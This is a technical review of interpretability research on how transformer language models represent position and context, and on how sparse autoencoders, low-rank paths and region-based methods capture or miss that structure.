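Song and Zhong prove that a smooth positional part must be close to low-rank. Let G be the T × T matrix of cosines between positional vectors, and let Δ_m be the largest m-th order difference in G, a measure of how abruptly it changes. For any k, there is a matrix G_k, built from the k slowest cosine waves and so of rank at most k, for which

‖G − G_k‖/T ≤ 6Δ_m/(8k)^m

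where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. For k = 10 and m = 2, the error is at most 0.0009 times Δ₂. The converse is false. If the positional vectors alternated between v and −v, their rank would be one but G would be as jagged as possible.

The paper's second theorem concerns attention. To set how much one token attends to another, an attention head takes the exponential of xᵀWx′, where x and x′ are the tokens' activations and W is a learned matrix. If each activation is a positional part plus a remainder, the exponential is a product of four factors: position with position, position with remainder, remainder with position, and remainder with remainder. All four use the same W, so a change to W that improves one factor could disturb the others.

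By the theorem, small overlap between the two kinds of directions solves this problem. Suppose W is a sum of four matrices, one for each pairing, each built from only a few directions of the relevant kinds. Then each factor depends almost entirely on its own matrix, with a relative error proportional to the largest overlap. A head could therefore combine "the same word" with "a nearby position" and adjust the two separately, though the theorem does not show that training will produce such a head.

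Song and Zhong found signs of such a structure in GPT-2. In many heads, W looks like the sum of a low-rank part aligned with about 20 leading positional directions and a diagonal part that affects all channels. The position-with-position term dominated the scores in a head that attends to neighbouring tokens, while the remainder-with-remainder term dominated in a head that attends to earlier copies of the same word.

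*Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) argues that position embeddings are not orthogonal to word embeddings, so no subspace can fully separate the two. This is a good argument against removing position by projection, but it matters less for Song and Zhong's split, which subtracts averages and is exact even when the parts are not orthogonal.

### Positional vectors and context windows

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same averages in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* to study why language models fail on texts longer than those they were trained on. Their positional vector is μ + pos_t. They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to produce several versions with different position encodings, including one with none. They averaged over 32,000 texts.

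After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinct positional vectors, but by the seventh layer every position had its own. To test whether the later vectors depend on the early ones, Dong and colleagues removed components from what attention passes on from the early tokens. They measured the effect on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In the version without position encoding, removing the positional vectors of the first four tokens raised perplexity from 7.6 to over 1,000, while removing everything except those vectors raised it only to 8.2.

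The contrast was weaker in a larger model. In Llama-3-8B, removing the positional vectors of the first few tokens raised perplexity from 6.7 to 17.2, and removing the rest raised it to 17.6. Yet removing less, by subtracting only pos_t and leaving μ in place, raised it to over 1,000. This is probably because later tokens attend heavily to the first one, so if an average vector replaces its unusual contribution, that average spreads to every later token. The size of the effect therefore depends on what replaces the removed component.

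*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a cleaner comparison for the leading principal component of the activations. One intervention set the component's strength to its overall average, and the other set it to its average at the same token position:

| Model | Loss without changes | Overall average | Position average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 |
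| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |

In the first three models, the position average preserves nearly everything that this direction contributes to prediction. In Pythia and Qwen it does not, so the direction's strength must also vary between texts in ways that affect prediction. This may happen in Qwen because its texts don't begin with a fixed start token, so the first activation can vary.

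Positional vectors also change abruptly beyond the context window, the longest text a model saw in training. When Dong and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B texts twice that long, perplexity rose from 6.7 to over 1,000, and the positional vectors beyond the window had a similarity of only 0.30 to those within it. Among their own models, those whose positional vectors stayed consistent also kept perplexity stable.

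They then edited the vectors directly. In the version without position encoding, they subtracted the positional vectors at the fourth layer and added a stretched copy, so that vectors learned for 2,048 positions covered twice as many. The first four tokens kept their original vectors. At 4,096 tokens, perplexity fell from over 1,000 to 15.6 without retraining, compared with 11.9 for the unmodified model at 2,048. This is strong evidence that the network uses the positional part. The method did less well at 8,192 tokens, where perplexity was 73.8, compared with 46.6 when the attention scores were rescaled instead.

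### Position in rotary models

Rotary encoding makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, so in principle these models should not represent absolute position. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the scores absolute position explains beyond what distance explains. In Llama-3.2-3B, it explained another 30% for the first five positions, about 3% for positions 12 to 24, and less after that. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average effect was about the same on random tokens as on ordinary text.

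They identify two sources. One is that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the number of terms in the attention average grows with position. The other is position-dependent content in the residual stream, part of which comes from the first token's activation, a fixed vector about 14 times as long as typical activations.

Ruscio and colleagues removed the single direction that best predicts position in Llama-3.2-1B, which reduced the effect by only 3%. They conclude that the part of the effect that comes through the residual stream is spread over many directions. This is compatible with a rank of about ten, because a curve that spans ten dimensions still varies in nine after one is removed. They also estimate that only 18% of the effect in this model comes through the residual stream, so no edit to the stream could have reduced it much.

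Plots of averaged activations are consistent with this. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found a clear helix in GPT-2 Large. In LLaMA-7B, which uses rotary encoding, the early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud. They point out that the plots can't show whether rotary encoding causes this shape or whether it arises because activations become more alike as the preceding text grows. Vision models differ in a similar way. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports about 20 SAE features for row and column in models with absolute encoding, and none comparable in rotary models.

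No published study appears to repeat Song and Zhong's full set of measurements on a language model released in 2025 or 2026. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) finds clusters by position in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, but the clusters reflect where in the prompt the researchers injected a concept, not the average activation at each position.

Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained a six-layer text encoder with separate channels for position (48) and meaning (720). Two principal components accounted for 94.1% of the variance of its learned position vectors, compared with 23.4% in an ordinary version. In later layers, however, the position channels represented sentence structure, with tokens from the same sentence close together. Sentences end at different places in different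 texts, so an average over texts would blur this structure and leave most of it in the residual.

### What remains in the residual

Song and Zhong say that the residual is "not negligible" and contains information about individual tokens, but they did not study it in detail. It is the most important part for finding sparse features because it should contain most of each event.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) later divided activations further in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences, each generated by one of three hidden tasks, and modelled an activation as the sum of a position average, a task vector and a vector for the current token. Because they knew the tasks and had many sequences for each, they could measure the interaction between task and token separately from the remaining variation.

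For sequences of rolls from biased dice, the sum of a task vector and a token vector described the activations well. At the last position, task and token left at most 2.5% of the variance unexplained, and their interaction made up at most 1.3% of the explained variance. In a second experiment, each token's probabilities depended on the previous token in a way that differed between tasks. The interaction's share then rose to 42% and 51% in the last two layers, so no such sum can describe the activations well there.

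The task part had a causal effect on the output. When Yan and colleagues replaced it with a chosen mixture of task vectors, the predictions moved close to those expected for that mixture. But the strength of a context signal can change within a text. They also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one persona and expressed its activations as a mixture of vectors for three personas. The weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95 as the statements accumulated. Song and Zhong's ctx_c is constant within a text, so this kind of growth would end up in the residual.

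Yan and colleagues also constructed a case in which no compact summary of the context works. They hid a string of balanced brackets among random tokens, so that predicting the next bracket could require matching one from much earlier. The number of open brackets left 58% to 84% of the variance in the activations unexplained, while the entire sequence of brackets so far left only about 3%.

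## Do language models carry a low-rank part that sparse features describe badly?

Averages over positions and texts can only recover a background that depends on position alone or text alone. An SAE doesn't have this restriction, but its only explicit background is a bias that is the same for every token. If activations contain a low-rank part that varies from token to token, the SAE has to reconstruct it from latents that are active very often.

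*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a few such latents that recur in differently trained SAEs for GPT-2. One is active on about 40% of tokens and grows stronger later in the text, while another is active on about 35% and is stronger at earlier positions. The ten densest latents often include pairs that point in almost exactly opposite directions. The paper conjectures that these pairs are a failure of optimisation, in which the less active latent cancels spurious activity in the other.

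### What do dense latents represent?

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then zeroed the activations' component in that subspace and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents, with either 16,384 or 32,768 latents in total. Removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. Longer training didn't eliminate dense latents either, since their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

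The density therefore comes from something in that subspace, because an optimiser that produced dense latents by itself would have produced them again. But the experiment doesn't show that the underlying signal is dense. Suppose 50 independent features, each active on 1% of tokens, all overlap with one direction. On 39% of tokens, at least one of them is active, so a latent along that direction could look dense although every feature is sparse. Removing the direction would remove this latent too. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are such mixtures, and they consider it an open problem to distinguish them from latents that represent a dense signal.

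They also found opposite pairs, and measured them with the score

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(w_i, w_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)

where w_i and d_i are the encoder and decoder directions of latent i. The score is close to 1 if some other latent is nearly opposite in both. (Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the team found none.) Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Nelson and colleagues' explanation for opposite pairs, that SAE codes can't be negative, is simpler than failed optimisation. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, proposed signed codes for features that can take both signs. An opposite pair that is active on most tokens is hard to distinguish from a rank-one background with a varying strength.

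Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B into six types:

| Type | What its activity follows | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in absolute value |
| Context-binding | the current subject of the passage | over 75% of changes under steering go the intended way |
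| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | over 20% of the encoder direction's length lies in the 10 weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other words | word class predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
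| Principal component | the leading principal component | cosine above 0.75 |

These types cover fewer than half of the dense latents, and only some of them look like context. At layer 25, nullspace latents make up about 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents about 20%, and both relate to the model's output. Position latents for sentences and paragraphs appear mainly before layer 10, and context-binding latents appear in the middle layers. Dense or low-rank structure is therefore not necessarily context.

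Nullspace latents can affect a model's predictions without favouring any particular token. The model's last matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each token, and the parts of the stream along the matrix's weakest directions barely change these scores directly. They still add to the length of the stream, which the model normalises before applying the matrix. A large component in these directions therefore shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues ablated a pair of nullspace latents that point in opposite directions, predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the normalisation factor fixed.

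### Can one direction have a different meaning in each text?

Context-binding latents stay active over long stretches of text. In one document, a pair of opposite latents at layer 12 seemed to switch between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair switched between healthcare and a press conference.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Sun and colleagues gave it at least 400 tokens of a document and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair was active. The model then continued the text three times: once without steering, and once steered towards each of the two latents. To steer it, they removed the activation's component in the space spanned by the pair and added one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that document. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled,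 or answered "unclear".

Among the cases where steering changed the verdict, 76.5% changed in the intended direction for one pair at layer 12, and 81.5% did for one pair at layer 13. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge found 2.4% to 5.1% of cases unclear when the phrases came from the same document, and 53% to 80% when they came from other documents.

Part of that last difference is expected because a continuation of an article about a casino will resemble phrases from the same article whatever the latent does. The changed verdicts are better evidence, since both sets of phrases came from one document. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that each latent has one abstract meaning that is hard to describe. But if the directions change meaning from text to text, a low-rank L could locate the context in the network's activations without revealing its content.

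### One strong direction, many latents

In Gemma-2-2B, a single pair of opposite latents consistently reconstructs most of the leading principal component. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that in models where this component accounts for at least 93% of the variance, an SAE often spreads it over dozens of latents that differ from run to run.

The reason is that TopK limits the number of active latents but not their strengths. Let v be the strong direction, a its strength on some token, and u any unit direction at right angles to v. The two unit directions

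d₁ = (v + u)/√2 and d₂ = (v − u)/√2

rebuild the component exactly, because av = (a/√2)(d₁ + d₂). The parts along u cancel. Since u is arbitrary, there are infinitely many such pairs, and training has no reason to prefer one. A penalty on strengths would favour the single latent v, whose strength is a, over the pair, whose strengths add up to about 1.41a. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error.

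These latents can make ablation results misleading. Ablating d₁ leaves (a/2)v − (a/2)u, which removes half of the strong component and adds a large spurious component along −u. In four models, removing only the part of each important latent that was perpendicular to v produced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latent, so most of the apparent importance came from disturbing the cancellation. Without the penalty, 47 of the 50 most important latents in GPT-2 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

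The proposed remedy is a rank-one path beside the SAE. One removes the component along v, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the component back afterwards:

x̂ = m + b + Df + v vᵀ(x − m)

Here m is the mean activation and f is the sparse code. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across the whole dictionary, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so one dominant direction does not explain most of the disagreement between SAEs.

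The dominant direction can hide errors. In the same experiments, the SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the leading component unexplained. SAEs with 64 active latents explained more of the variance outside that component than 64 principal components did, so the rest of the activations is not simply low-rank. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, likewise estimate the effective rank of residual streams at around 90% of the maximum, compared with about 60% for attention outputs. A low-rank part can therefore be only one component of the residual stream, even where it accounts for most of the variance.

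Gemma-2-2B is less affected. Its leading component accounts for 78% of the variance, and 87% of its 50 most important latents recurred even without the extra path. If Gemma has a low-rank part that SAEs handle badly, that part probably has more than one dimension.

### A low-rank path beside the dictionary

Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, test this possibility. Their hypothesis is that activations contain a low-rank, dense component that the model needs and that has no good sparse description. They add a linear path of rank r in parallel with the SAE, which gives a reconstruction of the form

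x̂ = b + BAx + Df

The matrix A has r rows and reduces the activation to r numbers, and B has r columns and turns those numbers back into an activation. For Gemma-2-2B with r = 24, A and B together have about 111,000 weights, the same number as 24 ordinary latents have. Unlike latents, the 24 numbers have no threshold and can be positive or negative.

Deng and colleagues tried the path with two kinds of SAE. BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a batch of tokens, so some tokens have more active latents than others. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a path of rank 24 reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At matched sparsity, it also improved two benchmark scores for both kinds of SAE. One measures how well a few latents predict a labelled property, and the other measures whether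 ablating the latents for one property leaves others intact.

The drop in dense latents doesn't by itself show that the model has a separate low-rank part. Because the low-rank path is always open, training favors using it for anything that is active on many tokens, including mixtures of sparse features. The path also takes the whole activation as its input, so BAx contains the part of each brief event that lies along the directions A selects. A random feature direction in 2,304 dimensions has about 10% of its length inside a given 24-dimensional subspace.

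The interventions are more informative. They measured cross-entropy, the average penalty for the model's next-token predictions:

| Removed from the activations | Cross-entropy, relative to the intact model |
|---|---|
| the component absorbed by the path | 7.5 times |
| the top 24 principal directions | 2.8 times |
| the 787 sparse features most aligned with the component | 2.9 times |

Removing the component also reduced topic classification accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, from 98.7% to chance. Ablating 2,048 sparse features aligned with topics barely changed it. Deng and colleagues call the component a "computational scaffold" and conclude that sparse dictionaries encode it redundantly, so removing hundreds of latents still leaves enough of it for the model to use.

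The amount of information in the component is harder to judge. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured a cross-entropy of about 3.0 for the intact Gemma-2-2B on encyclopedia text, and a 7.5-fold increase from there would give 22.5. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so assigning them all equal probability would give a cross-entropy of only 12.5. If the intact cross-entropy was similar here, the altered model was confidently wrong, not just missing information, which suggests that removing the component pushed later layers far outside their normal range. Topic classification has a similar problem, because a classifier fitted to intact activations can fail on altered ones that still contain the topic. Training a new classifier on the altered activations would be a stricter test.

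### How can nearly identical subspaces have such different effects?

Deng and colleagues describe the component's subspace as geometrically nearly identical to the top 24 principal directions, yet removing the component did far more damage than removing those directions. Several explanations are possible, and they have different consequences for the hypothesis.

Similarity between subspaces is usually an average, which can hide a direction that differs. If two 24-dimensional subspaces share 23 directions and their last directions are at right angles, the average squared cosine is still 96%. The remaining direction could have little variance but be essential for prediction, and PCA would miss it because it ranks directions by variance alone. This would support the idea that the model needs a component that variance does not reveal.

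Another is that when an activation is very large, removing a slightly tilted subspace can leave a large remainder. The first token's activation in Llama-3.2-1B is 14 times the typical length. If the subspace is tilted 5 degrees from that activation, removing the subspace leaves a remainder of 14 × sin 5° ≈ 1.2 typical lengths. The next layer normalises its input, so this remainder would determine what the layer receives from the first token. The component that Deng and colleagues found includes outlier dimensions, the few channels with unusually large values, so this could well matter in Gemma.

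The first token also influences all the others through attention. Many attention heads attend mostly to it when no other token is relevant, a pattern called an attention sink. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), removing the first feed-forward layer's output at the start token of Llama-3-8B prevented both the very large activation and the sinks. It also kept the activations spread over more directions, with an entropy of 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of 0.02. An intervention that damages this mechanism therefore changes the information later tokens receive from the whole text, even if it removes little content directly.

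How the low-rank part is removed may matter as well as which subspace it occupies. Principal directions are orthonormal, so projecting them out removes exactly the component inside their span. A learned path BA is a projection only if AB is the identity matrix. Suppose the path's output lies along v, but A measures the activation x along v + w. Subtracting the output then removes (v·x + w·x)v, while a projection would remove (v·x)v, so the amount is wrong whenever w·x is not zero. The mean also matters because PCA describes deviations from it, and one can either keep or delete the mean's component in the subspace.

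The increase in loss also depends on what replaces a component, as the comparison of overall and position averages showed. In Gemma-2-2B, replacing the leading component with even the overall average raised the loss by only 6%. Most of the 2.8-fold increase from removing 24 principal directions must therefore come from the other 23 directions, or from deleting components rather than replacing them with an average.

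One could separate these explanations by applying the same operation, with the same replacement, to both subspaces and reporting first tokens separately. If the gap disappears, the 7.5-fold increase mostly reflects how Deng and colleagues removed the component, rather than a property that distinguishes the component from the top principal directions. One could also rotate one subspace gradually into the other and measure where the loss rises. If it rises only when a particular direction changes, that direction is responsible.

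### Is a low-rank part missing from SAE reconstructions?

An SAE might also fail to reconstruct a low-rank part, which would then appear in the reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in this error in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used linear regression to predict the error vector x − x̂ from the activation x, fitting on 150,000 tokens and testing on another 97,000. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. Predicting only the squared length of the error was easier, with 70% to 95% of the variance explained.

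Some SAEs systematically produce reconstructions with too small a norm, so their error is partly a scaled copy of the activation. This shrinkage explains only some of the result. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation, and the similarity would be close to 1 if shrinkage were the whole explanation.

Linear predictability does not by itself show that a low-rank part is missing, because the regression matrix can have any rank up to the number of channels. Suppose a network has 2,304 orthogonal features, one per dimension, and an SAE has learned 2,000 of them perfectly. Its error is the projection of the activation onto the other 304 directions. The regression therefore predicts the error perfectly, although the error contains only sparse features that the SAE has not learned.

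Engels and colleagues think that unlearned features explain much of their result. They write the error as

x − x̂ = unlearned features + dense part + error introduced by the SAE

In their SAEs, the linearly predictable share of the error falls as the number of latents grows. For SAEs with about 60 active latents in the middle layers, the variance that neither the SAE nor the regression explains stays roughly constant. This fits the idea that larger SAEs learn more of the missing features. An SAE trained on the predictable part of the error left 54% of the variance in its data unexplained, compared with 59% for one trained on the unpredictable part. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability.

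Some linearly predictable error may remain however wide an SAE is, because when Engels and colleagues extrapolated the total error to unlimited width, it levelled off above the unpredictable part. However, they define the dense part as whatever does *not* lie in a low-dimensional subspace, such as noise or nonlinear features. An SAE could learn a 24-dimensional part by using pairs of opposite latents, but this would take up as many as 24 of its roughly 60 active latents.

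They also excluded the first 200 tokens of each text, where the largest activations usually occur. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* included those tokens and found that less than 0.3% of the total error lay along the leading component. SAEs thus reconstruct the strongest low-rank direction almost perfectly, even when they spread it over unstable latents. The error is predictable, so a low-rank path is worth trying, as Engels and colleagues suggest, but this predictability is only weak evidence that a low-rank part is missing. Limiting the regression matrix to rank 24 and measuring how much accuracy it loses would test this more directly.

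### One subspace, or a different one in each region?

A single matrix BA assumes that the low-rank part uses the same few directions everywhere. Activations could instead be low-rank only locally, as in the case of 1,000 documents that each have their own topic direction. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, modelled activations with a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), an older statistical method that divides a space into regions and fits a separate subspace in each. An activation in region k has the form

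x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

where μ_k is the region's centre, the columns of W_k span its subspace, z holds the coordinates in that subspace, and ε is noise with its own variance in each channel. Under this model, each region is a Gaussian distribution with covariance W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the diagonal covariance of the noise. Training adjusts the centres, subspaces, noise and region frequencies to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The model then computes the probability that a new activation belongs to each region.

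Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations per MFA. Every region had 10 dimensions, so an MFA with 8,000 regions has 80,000 local directions. Together, the offsets can therefore cover all 2,304 channels of Gemma, even though they are low-rank within each region.

Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose local directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others were broad, such as one for film and television genres. Gemma's regions mostly followed individual tokens, while Llama's more often followed topics. The boundaries are partly arbitrary, because related regions often lie side by side. Of 670 regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

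On a benchmark for locating causal variables, one changes the part of the activation that a method assigns to a variable and checks whether the model's answers change accordingly. Three of the variables are attributes of a place or other entity, and the fourth is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question:

| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS (supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
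| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

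PCA, which uses one set of directions for all activations, did worse than the MFA on seven of the eight tasks. This is the most direct evidence here against a single global subspace, at least for variables of this kind. But Shafran and colleagues trained the MFAs for this test on the benchmark's training data and took the other methods' scores from the paper that introduced the benchmark, so some of the MFAs' advantage over SAEs may come from the training data.

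In Gemma, the centres alone were enough for the three attributes, with scores of 86, 64 and 59. The score for the position of the answer fell from 80 to 39 without the local subspaces. So an activation's region can be used to tell what the text is about, but a pointer to one of several answers depends on variation within a region.

Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of each decomposition people can interpret, weighting each part by its length. The MFA scored 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29, but the scores are not fully comparable. An MFA decomposition has two parts, the centre and the offset, while an SAE decomposition has one for each active latent. Graduate students judged the offset by whether it placed the activation near others with a shared meaning, while a language model judged each latent by whether its published description matched the text.

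Moving activations towards a region's centre changed the topic of generated text more effectively than adding SAE directions in most settings. It roughly doubled the median score in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama, except at layer 8. Prompting the model worked better than either method. Using more regions did not consistently improve steering.

SAEs remained better at reconstruction in every setting. An SAE can combine any of its latents on a given token, while an MFA mostly relies on one region and its 10 directions. If "Okafor" appears in a legal text, an SAE can combine a latent for the name with one for the topic, but an MFA needs a region or a local direction for that combination. As the number of independent features grows, the number of combinations quickly exceeds any practical number of regions.

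A model could have both kinds of low-rank structure, with a few directions that are active everywhere, as Deng and colleagues propose, and further subspaces that matter only in certain regions. The angles between the fitted subspaces W_k would help to distinguish shared directions from region-specific ones. Directions shared by almost all regions could move into one global path, but adding the others would raise its rank.

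### Features with more than one dimension

Some features may need several dimensions even when they are sparse. Engels and colleagues point to earlier work that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. A circular representation lies in a plane, so it has rank two, but it need not be active on most tokens.

An SAE has to cover such a circle with separate directions. If one latent is active at a time and N latents are equally spaced, the worst error is sin(π/N) times the circle's radius. Keeping the error below 5% of the radius requires 63 latents. A two-dimensional block represents every point exactly with two numbers. An SAE would need fewer latents if several could be active per token, but its dictionary still wouldn't include the relationship between them.

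*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces individual latents with blocks of r directions. The encoder computes r coordinates for each block, and only the s blocks with the longest coordinate vectors stay active. Training minimises

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_k ‖D_k E_k‖_*

where D_k and E_k are the decoder and encoder matrices of block k. Here the nuclear norm limits the dimension of each block, not the rank of a background shared by all tokens. The paper proves that one block can represent a multi-dimensional feature and that, with unlimited data, every optimal solution under its assumptions recovers the feature's subspace.

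*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies a similar method to models that control robots. In its illustration, a single block with three coordinates reconstructs a helix that an SAE breaks into short arcs. The blocks found in the robot models correspond to properties such as task state and episode progress.

The other models can be described as blocks that differ in their number of dimensions and in how many tokens they are active on. An ordinary latent is a one-dimensional block active on few tokens, and the path of Deng and colleagues is a 24-dimensional block active on every token. Between these extremes, a topic might use a three-dimensional block only in some documents. A method with blocks of different sizes would not have to classify the topic as "sparse" or "background" in advance.

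The drawback is less detail within each block. For any invertible matrix R, replacing D_k by D_k R and multiplying the coordinates by R⁻¹ leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the data determine at most the subspace, not its axes. For a circle, the subspace may be all there is to know. But if a plane contains 20 separate sparse features, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic test, a single block would reliably recover the plane without distinguishing the features.

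## Can context be separated by how slowly it changes?

A topic active in only a few documents is hard to classify as a sparse feature or background context, but while it is present, it changes little from one token to the next. Methods that ignore token order cannot use this slow change. Other methods keep the tokens in order and look for context among slowly changing signals.

### Slowness as a separating assumption

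Signal processing has long used this idea to separate mixed recordings. Miettinen, Illner and colleagues (2014), in *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices*, model the channels as x_t = Ωz_t, where z_t contains uncorrelated sources and Ω is an unknown invertible matrix. The ordinary covariance of the channels does not determine Ω. If we rescale the channels so that their covariance is the identity matrix, Ω becomes a rotation Q, and every rotation fits equally well. The covariance between channels τ steps apart contains more information. After the rescaling it equals

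Q Λ_τ Qᵀ

where Λ_τ is a diagonal matrix with each source's correlation with itself τ steps later. Suppose there are two sources, a topic with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens and a name with a correlation of 0. The eigenvectors of this matrix are then the directions of the topic and the name. If both correlations were 0.5, the matrix would be half the identity, and every rotation would fit again.

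*Determining the signal dimension in second order source separation* (2018) notes that this kind of method cannot distinguish sources whose autocorrelations are equal at every lag considered. *Blind Source Separation* (2016) adds that results are unreliable in practice when the autocorrelations are similar. Such similarity is likely with thousands of features. Ogawa and Matsumoto (2026), in *Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage*, show that non-Gaussian sources remove the same rotational ambiguity, so sparsity and slowness can partly replace each other. But they also assume at least as many channels as sources, which is not true under superposition.

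Separating context from events is easier than separating every source. Suppose that in X = L + DS + E all parts have mean zero, and that the codes and errors at one token are uncorrelated with everything at other tokens. The covariance between neighbouring tokens then comes from L alone, so the columns of this covariance matrix lie in the span of the background directions, even if D has more columns than rows. A limit on rank still lets feature directions exchange background directions with L, but this ambiguity disappears if L is also uncorrelated with the codes at the same token. The weak point is the assumption that codes are uncorrelated across tokens. Names and phrases recur, so the sparse part also contributes to the covariance between tokens.

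*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) allows such dependence. In its model, each latent variable depends linearly on earlier latents and on other latents at the same token, and the latents are identifiable up to order and scale. However, the model assumes an invertible linear map between latents and activations, which rules out superposition. It also assumes the latents have a smooth, strictly positive probability density, which rules out codes that are exactly zero on most tokens.

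### The independence built into sparse autoencoders

Lubana and colleagues derive the independence assumption of ordinary SAEs by treating training as Bayesian inference. For a text of T tokens, the SAE minimises

Σ_t ( ‖x_t − Dz_t‖² + λR(z_t) )

where z_t is the code of token t and R is a sparsity penalty, such as the sum of the strengths. Minimising this sum is equivalent to maximising

∏_t exp(−‖x_t − Dz_t‖²) × ∏_t exp(−λR(z_t))

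By Bayes' rule, the most probable codes maximise the likelihood times the prior. If the errors are Gaussian, the left-hand product is the likelihood of the activations, so the right-hand product is the prior over the codes. The prior has one factor per token, so the codes are independent, and the factor is the same for every token, so they are identically distributed. Lubana and colleagues also write the limits on active latents in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs as sums over tokens, and reach the same conclusion for these SAEs.

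A prior does not force the codes to be independent, so similar neighbouring activations can still have similar codes. The prior matters when several codes fit about equally well, because the loss does not reward reusing the previous token's latents. BatchTopK also allows later tokens to have more active latents than earlier ones.

To compare the prior with real activations, Lubana and colleagues projected each token's activation in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B onto the span of the preceding tokens' activations. With 500 tokens of context, this explained up to 80% of the variance. In Gemma, 500 vectors can span 500 of the 2,304 dimensions, so the projection would explain about 22% of the variance even for vectors with no preferred direction. The projection also uses the current activation to choose its 500 coefficients, so it measures overlap with the past, not whether the past could forecast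 the activation.

They also found that the activations' dimension grows with position. Their estimate of dimension at a given position is

1 / (average squared cosine between activations from different documents)

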